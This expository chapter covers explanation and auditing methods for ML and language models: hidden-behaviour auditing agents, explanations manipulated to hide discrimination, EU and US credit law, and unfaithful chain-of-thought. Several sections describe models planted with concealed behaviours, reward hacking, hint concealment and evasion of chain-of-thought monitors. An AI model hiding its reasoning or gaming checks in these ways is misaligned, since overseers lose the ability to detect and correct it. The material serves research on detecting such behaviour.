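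An investigating agent, itself a language model, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, including one with ordinary chat alone.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Configurations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 35.5% |
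| Other ways of prompting, with inputs the agent wrote itself | 3 | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records from an automated auditing program, Petri | 1 | 30.9% |
| The same ways of prompting, with varied inputs written by another model | 3 | 51.6–58.0% |
| Tools that read or change the model's internals | 5 | About 35% on average |

The best tool prompts another model to write 20 or 100 varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text rather than as an assistant. Another tool prompts the target model to write what a user might say. When the target was the model that favours Anthropic researchers, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's replies to these users with its replies to others, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the versions trained less strongly against admitting it. Ordinary chat rarely revealed the favouritism,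 because the agent had no reason to mention Anthropic.

Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped on one of the four groups, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admission. They raised the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On both groups with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points, so the effects nearly cancel out across the benchmark.

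Varied prompts also had uneven success. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It had an obvious advantage there, because it makes a model write plain text and these models had learned from plain text. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows whether a naturally occurring fault would be more like those learned from documents or those learned from conversations.

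The headline figure of 58.0% also overstates the agent's usefulness in one respect, because an auditor who receives ten guesses, one of them right, still has to work out which one it is. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger agent might do better with the same tools.

### From a tool's output to the agent's conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model that already knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output pointed towards it. In another, a model saw all of the output and made ten guesses at the behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the agent, and the researchers found three reasons.

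The agent often didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the target model continue plain text, it never did. The version with automatic inputs did this for the agent, which explains much of the difference between 35% and 58%.

Tools also distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as a wish for self-preservation. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards "honesty" reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it made models report faults they didn't have.

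Finally, recognising evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery. A judge who knows the answer would accept those summaries as strong evidence, so a high score from such a judge doesn't show that an investigator will find the answer.

### Limits of a search

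Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the output. Sheshadri's group acknowledge that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow behaviour can also leave readable traces in its activations. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

A planted fault can also be too weak to test a tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a 2026 check of 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The 56 models in the main results are a separate set, and all of them showed their behaviours more than the original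 model did. The check still matters for any such benchmark, because failing to find a behaviour that hardly ever appears is little evidence about the tool.

Results also depend on the resources available to the searcher. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. An auditor model invents a scenario, the target model responds, and a panel of judge models scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The researchers tested four auditor-target pairs, with about 20 runs per pair in each condition.

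Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum either way. Giving the auditor records of the target's performance on a related test raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper about that test, so the description of the test probably gave the auditor better ideas for scenarios. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study. A low score can therefore result from the auditor's poor choice of scenarios, even if the target model would misbehave in others.

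Expectations can limit an automated searcher in a similar way. Li and colleagues' agent was less successful with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. They suspect that the language model behind the agent favours familiar associations.

For these reasons, a failed search doesn't prove that there is no fault. Suppose the tester of the loan model had chosen 1,000 incomes at random between $20,000 and $60,000 and compared each with the income one dollar higher. Only one of the 40,000 possible pairs crosses the cliff, so the tester would have had a 97.5% chance of missing it. Halving finds the cliff in 18 queries, but only because the tester varies a single feature and starts with one refused and one accepted application.

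Finding a failure does not reveal its cause. The 35-point jump at $40,000 could come from one rule or several, and only further tests at higher debts can show that income alone adds 15 points and that income combined with low debt adds the other 20. In image classifiers, Casper's group attribute the confusion of envelopes and cartons when a cat is present to bias in the training data. They attribute another failure, in which black and white birds lead to the answer "killer whale", to the way the network represents images. Changing the data might fix the first failure but not the second. Once the search has produced a failing input, the engineer can look for the training examples that most influenced the output, which might show whether mislabelled or unrepresentative pictures were responsible.

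## Explaining a decision when the explainer has an interest in it

Engineers debugging a model want to know why it failed, but a lender that has refused someone a loan may prefer an explanation that the person can't easily challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a setting cooperative when everyone wants the same thing, and adversarial when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Debugging, scientific research and a company's work with doctors on a system that detects skin cancer are cooperative, while disputes over loans, jobs, university places and bail are adversarial.

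People learn to trust an expert's explanations partly by testing them over time, and an expert who gives false ones risks losing that trust. A loan applicant often gets only one decision and one explanation, so a lender risks much less by giving a false one.

Suppose the lender in the loan example changes its rules so that women need an income of $44,000 wherever men need $40,000. A woman with five years in her job, an income of $42,000 and a debt of $8,000 now scores 40 and doesn't get the loan, while a man with the same figures scores 75 and gets it. The lender can explain her score with Shapley values by comparing her with any of three successful applicants, who all have five years in the job and $8,000 of debt.

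| Baseline | Points attributed to income | Points attributed to sex |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who earns $46,000 | −35 | 0 |
| A man who earns $46,000 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| A man who earns $42,000 | 0 | −35 |

All three rows are correct, but a lender that feared a lawsuit would choose the first. It could also truthfully tell the woman that she would have got the loan with an income of $44,000, and leave out that she would also have got it if she were a man.

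### The argument against relying on the explanation

Bordt and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A complicated model's decision has many possible explanations, because different methods measure different things.
3. Nothing in the model marks one of these as the true reason. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model altogether, but they can't show which of the remaining ones is correct.
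4. The provider chooses the method and its settings, and usually the model and the reference data as well.
5. The provider gains from an explanation that nobody can contest, and an outsider can rarely prove that its choices were unreasonable.

"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" concludes that explanations of single decisions can't meet the law's objectives in adversarial settings. Many explanations of the same decision are defensible, so the provider can pick a convenient one without lying or tampering with anything.

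The claim that no true reason exists is convincing for a question as loose as "Why did you refuse me?" but too strong for more precise questions. For example, a single query to the system can establish whether the woman would have got the loan if the lender had recorded her as a man. Much of the lender's freedom in explaining the refusal comes from choosing which question to answer, and a regulator could take that freedom away by specifying the question.

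### How much choice the provider has

Honest methods often disagree, and Bordt and colleagues show how many further choices a provider has, using small public datasets:

- **Method.** They explained one person's predicted income with four methods. SHAP gave a large attribution to age, while an attribution based on DiCE's counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains.
- **Counterfactual.** On German credit data with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for the same model.
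- **Model.** They trained a tree-based model and a logistic regression on the credit data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the tree-based model also worked for the logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.
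- **Reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, they explained the same decision twice. Comparing the person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other, as in the table above.

In another test, two models of diabetes patients agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction depending on the model. A lender with two equally accurate models could therefore choose the one with the more convenient explanations.

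The researchers also trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. SHAP describes what a model computes and isn't meant to measure accuracy. But a patient or applicant could easily take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the model is good.

These experiments show that the choices exist, but they don't measure how often a provider could find a harmless explanation for a discriminatory decision. If a model relied heavily on sex, some methods might give the provider very few such explanations to choose from.

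### Models built to mislead

A dishonest owner can go further and design the model so that its explanations look harmless. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this for both kinds of explanation. LIME and similar methods explain a model partly from its outputs for artificial inputs, which may reveal little about how the model treats real people.

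In their attribution experiment, the researchers used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and a classifier that made every prediction from race alone. They then built versions that made the same predictions but produced misleading LIME explanations. In every case, the explanation shifted importance from race to meaningless features the researchers had added to the data.

The counterfactual experiment used data on communities and crime. An auditor checks a model's fairness by comparing how much people in two groups would have to change to get a better result. The researchers trained neural networks for which the required changes looked similar for both groups, but slightly altering the favoured group's data made the search find much smaller changes for that group. The table gives the average distance between a person's data and the counterfactual.

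| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group after the slight alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| The same method, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| A method guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor using Wachter and colleagues' method would see almost no difference between the groups, while the owner could offer the favoured group advice that was 20 times easier to follow. A careful auditor using DiCE might notice the gap. Testing accuracy wouldn't reveal the manipulation, because every manipulated network's accuracy was within 1% of an ordinary network's.

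Slack and colleagues built these models to deceive particular explanation methods, so the results show that deception is possible but don't measure how common it is. An auditor could make it harder by not revealing in advance which method they will use. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who reads the code could in principle discover a deliberate attack. If the explainer instead chose a convenient method or model, there would be no comparable evidence to find.

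### Testing the model directly

To check even that an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to be able to query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner should then ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions instead. For the lender with different thresholds for men and women, a test could go like this:

1. Run past applications through the model and confirm that it reproduces the lender's real decisions. Otherwise the lender could supply a different model for the test.
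2. Copy real applications, change only the applicant's sex, and count how many decisions change.
3. Compare the shares of men and women who get loans, using applications that the examiner has chosen. Equal shares are known as demographic parity.
4. Make the same comparison among people who would repay. Equal shares here are known as equal opportunity. This is harder, because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

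Suppose 5% of the women who apply earn between $40,000 and $43,999 and have low debt. Only the decisions about these women change in the second step, so each randomly chosen application from a woman has a 5% chance of exposing the rule. With 100 such applications, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Comparing groups on real records would also have exposed the race-based classifier in Slack and colleagues' experiment, because its predictions for real defendants split perfectly by race. Changing a feature in a copied record is less reliable when the owner is dishonest, because the altered record may not resemble any real person's. The examiner therefore needs both kinds of test.

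Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which legal questions an examiner can settle with queries alone. Access to the code and training data would allow stronger tests, such as retraining the model with different settings. But this testing would take a lot of staff time, and the examiner still couldn't prove that one reasonable setting was the right one.

Bordt and colleagues also consider banning opaque models where society won't accept any discretion by the provider. Anyone who read a published scorecard would see the $44,000 rule. But they knew of no research on how interpretable models hold up when their owner has something to hide, and they warn that a ban could impede innovation. Whatever the remedy, they want legislators to say what explanations are for, because direct testing may serve some of those purposes better.

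They still consider post-hoc explanations useful in cooperative settings. Their claim that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model is best read as a claim about explanations from the provider. They concede that the examiner's own tests may closely resemble an explanation method, but the important difference is that the examiner designs and runs them.

### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

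A regulator can't conclude that a lender complies with non-discrimination law just because the lender's explanations show no sign of discrimination. The lender may have chosen a baseline that gives sex an attribution of zero, or built the model to produce misleading explanations. Even honest explanations wouldn't be enough, because a local explanation covers only one person, and a rule can discriminate through its effect on a group.

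Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all with low debt, apply under the lender's original rules, which don't use sex. If 70 of the men and 40 of the women earn at least $40,000, the lender accepts 70% of the men and 40% of the women. It can give each of the 60 women it refuses the perfectly faithful explanation that her income was too low. No number of these explanations would reveal the difference in acceptance rates unless somebody counted the decisions by sex. The regulator would then have to ask whether the income threshold is justified, for example by how well it predicts repayment, and answering that requires evidence about the world as well as the model.

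An explanation that attributes a decision partly to race or sex can be a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because a model may use race only to correct its other inputs. The evidence has to come from the decisions and from how the model responds when the examiner changes its inputs.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information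 about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which isn't binding in the way an article is, so scholars disagreed for years about whether people had a right to an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court therefore saw clear indications that the information was false.

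The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

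The Court wrote that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. It didn't rule that such counterfactual information is always sufficient. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says that such information "could" be appropriate.

A single counterfactual chosen by the lender would be a poor way to meet this standard. The woman who needed $44,000 would learn nothing about the use of her sex. If the lender had to report the effect of varying each piece of data it used, it would have to tell her that changing her sex alone would have secured the loan. For the applicant in the original example, who earns $32,000 and owes $15,000, a suitable notice might say:

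- the lender used income, debt and years in the job;
- the applicant would have got the loan with an income of at least $40,000 and a debt of at most $10,000;
- neither change would have been enough alone;
- years in the job made no difference to the decision.

The applicant's Shapley values contain none of the last three facts. LIME also falls short because it describes an approximation, while the Court asks for the principles the company "actually applied".

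Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems in making a decision. The person affected can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring of individuals. The article doesn't prescribe a method, but describing the process and providing counterfactual information seems the natural way to comply. An attribution alone wouldn't explain what part the lender's staff played.

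It isn't clear whether people can use this right, set out in Article 86, yet. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. But an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including those that classify them, while leaving Article 86 itself unchanged. For credit scoring, the postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, which could exempt many existing scoring models.

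### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. Feature attributions fit this duty better than they fit the European one, because a lender can turn the largest negative attributions into a list of main reasons. The baseline affects which reasons appear on the list. "Insufficient income" would be a true reason for refusing the woman who earned $42,000, but it would hide the rule that treated her differently from a man.

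The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it added that lenders can't just tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the date for the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. Their withdrawal doesn't repeal the duty itself, which the circulars only interpreted.

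A larger change concerns what counts as discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, that removes from Regulation B the idea of "disparate impact", under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons isn't among the three changes. Disparate impact had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

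On the CFPB's new reading, accepting 70% of men and 40% of women wouldn't by itself breach the Act, but setting a separate income threshold for women still would. That makes it more important to find out whether a model uses sex, which a lender can hide with a convenient explanation. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers say the courts may not accept the new reading. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

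### How a limited explanation helps someone object

The CJEU gives the main argument for explanations that fall short of proof. People have a right to contest an automated decision and give their point of view, and they can't fully use that right without understanding the reasons for the decision. Someone who learns that the lender recorded a debt of $15,000 can object that the true figure is $5,000. For that purpose, the explanation only has to name the data and show that it mattered, even if it isn't the one true reason for the decision.

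An explanation also commits the provider to a statement that others can check. The explanation given to the Austrian customer was apparently false, but its contradiction with the refusal became evidence against the credit agency. Counterfactuals are especially useful for such checks because they are specific, as when a lender promises a loan at an income of $44,000.

Applicants can learn still more by comparing their explanations. Suppose the lender also refuses a loan to a man with low debt and an income of $38,000, and tells him that $40,000 would have been enough. If he compares letters with the woman who needed $44,000, they will see that the lender set them different thresholds, even though both letters are true and neither mentions sex. Bordt and colleagues mention such pooling as a limited form of outside testing. It depends on applicants finding one another, so a regulator that could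 require the lender to hand over all its letters could do it much better.

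## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask the model for a reason for each refusal. The reply costs almost nothing and usually reads well. Suppose the model refuses the applicant from the loan example, then writes that the income was too low, the debt too high and the job too recent. If the model's decisions follow the lender's points rules, the job had nothing to do with the refusal, but the lender can't tell that from the wording.

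### Traces, summaries and justifications

A user may see any of three texts about an answer:

- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model generates before its answer. The model generates each new word from all the text so far, so the trace can influence the answer.
- A summary of the trace often replaces it on the user's screen. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, a different model writes the summaries for Claude, and no setting returns the raw trace. The newest Claude models don't return even the summary unless the developer asks for it.
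- A justification is what the model writes when someone asks for its reasons afterwards. It can't have influenced an answer that already existed.

A trace can be unfaithful because the prompt can also affect the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore sets three requirements for a faithful trace: the trace contains the information needed for the answer, the prompt adds almost nothing to that information, and the answer depends on the trace. A summary of a faithful trace can still leave out the sentence that affected the answer. A justification need not be connected to the original calculation, since anyone who saw the application and the refusal could write a sensible one.

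*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example with no trick in the prompt. When asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answer "yes" to both and give a coherent argument each time. The arguments don't mention the bias that produced the answers. Researchers still often treat reasoning traces as a way to interpret a model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems did so.

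### Testing the reasons a model names

An outsider can treat each reason the model names as a claim about its behaviour and test it. The factor is necessary for the answer if changing it alone changes the answer, and sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything else is changed. For the refused applicant, the new values can come from the successful reference customer.

| Named reason | Only this factor changes | Everything else changes |
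|---|---|---|
| Low income | Refused (47 points) | Refused (40 points) |
| High debt | Refused (32 points) | Refused (55 points) |
| Recent job | Refused (40 points) | Granted (67 points) |

Six queries are enough to identify the recent job as the false reason. It fails both tests, while income and debt each pass the sufficiency test.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues applied both tests to current models in September 2026. In one task, a model read a client profile with 18 features and chose the best match from 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments, such as an attempt to get around the model's restrictions (a jailbreak) or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 invented cases. The model also had to name, from a fixed list, the three factors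 that most influenced its answer, and was told to consider whether each factor was necessary or sufficient.

To test necessity, the researchers replaced a client's feature with a very different value or deleted a risky segment. To test sufficiency, they marked the other 17 features as unknown or deleted the other risky segments. They ran each altered input three times. A factor's necessity score was the share of runs in which the answer changed, and its sufficiency score was the share in which the answer stayed the same.

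| Average result | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the model's order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation between the model's order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| The same comparison on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The averages cover Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Pawar and colleagues count each level as a separate model, so GPT-5.4 accounts for four of the eight models in each average.

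In the advisor task, the comparison with unnamed factors is a hard test because it sets the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed factors against the lowest-scoring of three named ones. Each score comes from only three runs, so some of the 15 will also score well by chance. The models' lists did contain real information, since the first factor listed had an average necessity of 0.731, against 0.698 for the strongest unnamed factor. But the second and third scored only 0.583 and 0.482, so a reader can't assume that the list contains the three most influential factors.

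For prompts, the models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. An operator who relied on the explanations to adjust a filter would concentrate on the wrong category. However, some of the measured necessity reflects sensitivity to wording. In a check with two of the models, the researchers replaced a risky segment with different wording of the same kind of risk, and the rating still changed in about 31% of runs.

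More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. As its reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40% for advisor responses and from 25% to 3% for prompt ratings. The order of the named factors did not improve steadily.

### Self-explanations compared with separate methods

Model-agnostic post-hoc methods such as LIME also work on language models. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (June 2026) compared such methods with the models' explanations of their own answers. The task was entity resolution, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 and the other a Nikon D750.

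Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B answered questions about pairs of records from ten datasets. With each answer, the model scored the importance of every attribute, such as title or price, and wrote an edited pair of records meant to reverse the answer. The separate methods produced the same two kinds of explanation by querying the model repeatedly. Lemon adapts LIME to record pairs, Certa copies in values from other records until the answer changes, and Minun searches for the shortest edits that change it.

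The researchers tested each counterfactual by submitting it to the model. To test the importance scores, they removed the top-ranked 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted the model's F1 score. Their faithfulness score is the area under this curve. Lower is better because removing the features that matter should make the F1 score drop sharply early on.

| Measure | Better | Self-explanations | Separate methods |
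|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that changed the answer, whole attributes | Higher | 0.63–0.81 | 0.82–1 |
| Faithfulness score, whole attributes | Lower | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness score, single words | Lower | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |

Part of this advantage comes from how the methods are designed. Certa's counterfactuals worked every time because it keeps changing the records until the model's answer flips. Lemon and Certa also calculate importance by altering features, which is close to what the faithfulness score measures. Still, it is risky for a user to accept an untested edit, since about a fifth of the models' own counterfactuals failed even by the best of these averages.

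Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores, and examined 20 replies from each. None of the models had run a full algorithm such as LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formula, but in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described a different method from one record to the next. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the full algorithm.

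An engineer most needs an explanation when the answer is wrong. With two of the three prompting styles, Claude's importance scores were much less faithful for wrong answers than for right ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of this gap, and the separate explanation methods had almost no gap.

The separate methods need a lot of computation, because each altered record requires another call to the model. The study's hybrid method, Ellmer, uses three different prompts to get the model's explanation and keeps the features that appear most often. Certa, Lemon or Minun then tests only those features. The resulting explanations were nearly as good as those from the full search and took far less computation.

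### Hints that decide an answer

For reasoning traces, the usual test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the trace mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), the researchers first asked multiple-choice questions without a hint. They then added one, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and kept the cases in which the model switched to B. Another language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence:

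acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

One question asked which culture was once called the temple-mound builders. A model that had correctly chosen "Mississippian" switched to "Hohokam" when the professor chose that answer. A faithful trace gives the professor's choice as the deciding factor, while an unfaithful one only contains the claim that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

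| Hint | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 6% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Chua and Evans suspect that earlier training methods rewarded models for concealing hints in their prompts. When they used GPT-4o to grade pairs of responses, it preferred those that didn't mention the hint. Training that rewards only correct final answers avoids this pressure, but it doesn't reward models for disclosing hints either.

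Anthropic researchers also published a hint test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it mattered, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three methods of grading the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

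A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint for words connected with that hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

These shares are rough because the search words included "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and because a trace is far longer than an answer and so more likely to contain them. But some differences are too large for that to explain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used the words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

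*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from experiments on small models that a trace can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Checking whether traces mention hints also becomes less informative as models improve, because fewer hints mislead them.

Results from 2026 give other reasons for caution. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in cases where the model couldn't reach the answer without a trace. Some researchers had argued that traces would be reliable in such cases. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use its traces, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's safety overview adds that the evidence that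 Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

### Predicting a model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They measure

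gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 possible errors, so the gain is 30%.

Five language models served as the observers. They predicted how 18 models, including some of the observers and models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, would answer 7,000 questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% isn't attainable because models answer inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, the highest attainable gain was about 78%, and the measured gain was about 36%.

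Replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This reduction suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but most of the gain comes from information that another capable model could supply.

In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, so a good overall average doesn't mean explanations are reliable on every subject. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs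 similar tests with people as well as language models.

### Attribution to prompts and documents

Language models often answer from a document in the prompt, and a user may want to know which passage the answer came from. Occlusion works here as it does for other inputs. The user divides the document into passages, deletes one at a time and runs the model again:

aᵢ = P(answer | whole document) − P(answer | document without passage i)

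P is the probability that the model gives its original answer. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the user can estimate P by running each version several times and counting how often that answer appears. Pawar and colleagues use a simple form of this method when they delete risky segments.

Suppose a lender's AI assistant tells a customer that repaying early costs $200. It gives this answer 95% of the time when it has the whole contract, but only 10% of the time when clause 14 is deleted, so the clause gets an attribution of 0.85. If the contract's summary page also states the fee, deleting either passage alone may not change how often the assistant gives this answer, and both passages then get an attribution of zero. To detect their effect, the user then has to delete both together or mask random sets of passages, as LIME does.

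This kind of attribution suits debugging, such as finding the sentence behind a wrong answer or the instruction behind an unwanted one. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model may have misread the passage.

A citation that a model writes beside its answer is a self-explanation. For example, an assistant might say that a lender's fee is $200 and cite a clause in the contract. The clause may support the answer even if the model took the fee from its training data. A customer can still check the fee by reading the clause, but an engineer needs to know where the answer came from, because the assistant might keep answering "$200" after the lender changes the contract. Changing the fee to $300 in a test copy and asking again would show whether the answer depends on the contract.

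### Tasks for a self-explanation

Self-explanations are an easy source of hypotheses for debugging. The engineer tests each factor listed in the explanation, as Ellmer does, and also some that aren't listed, since Pawar and colleagues found that influential factors are often missing.

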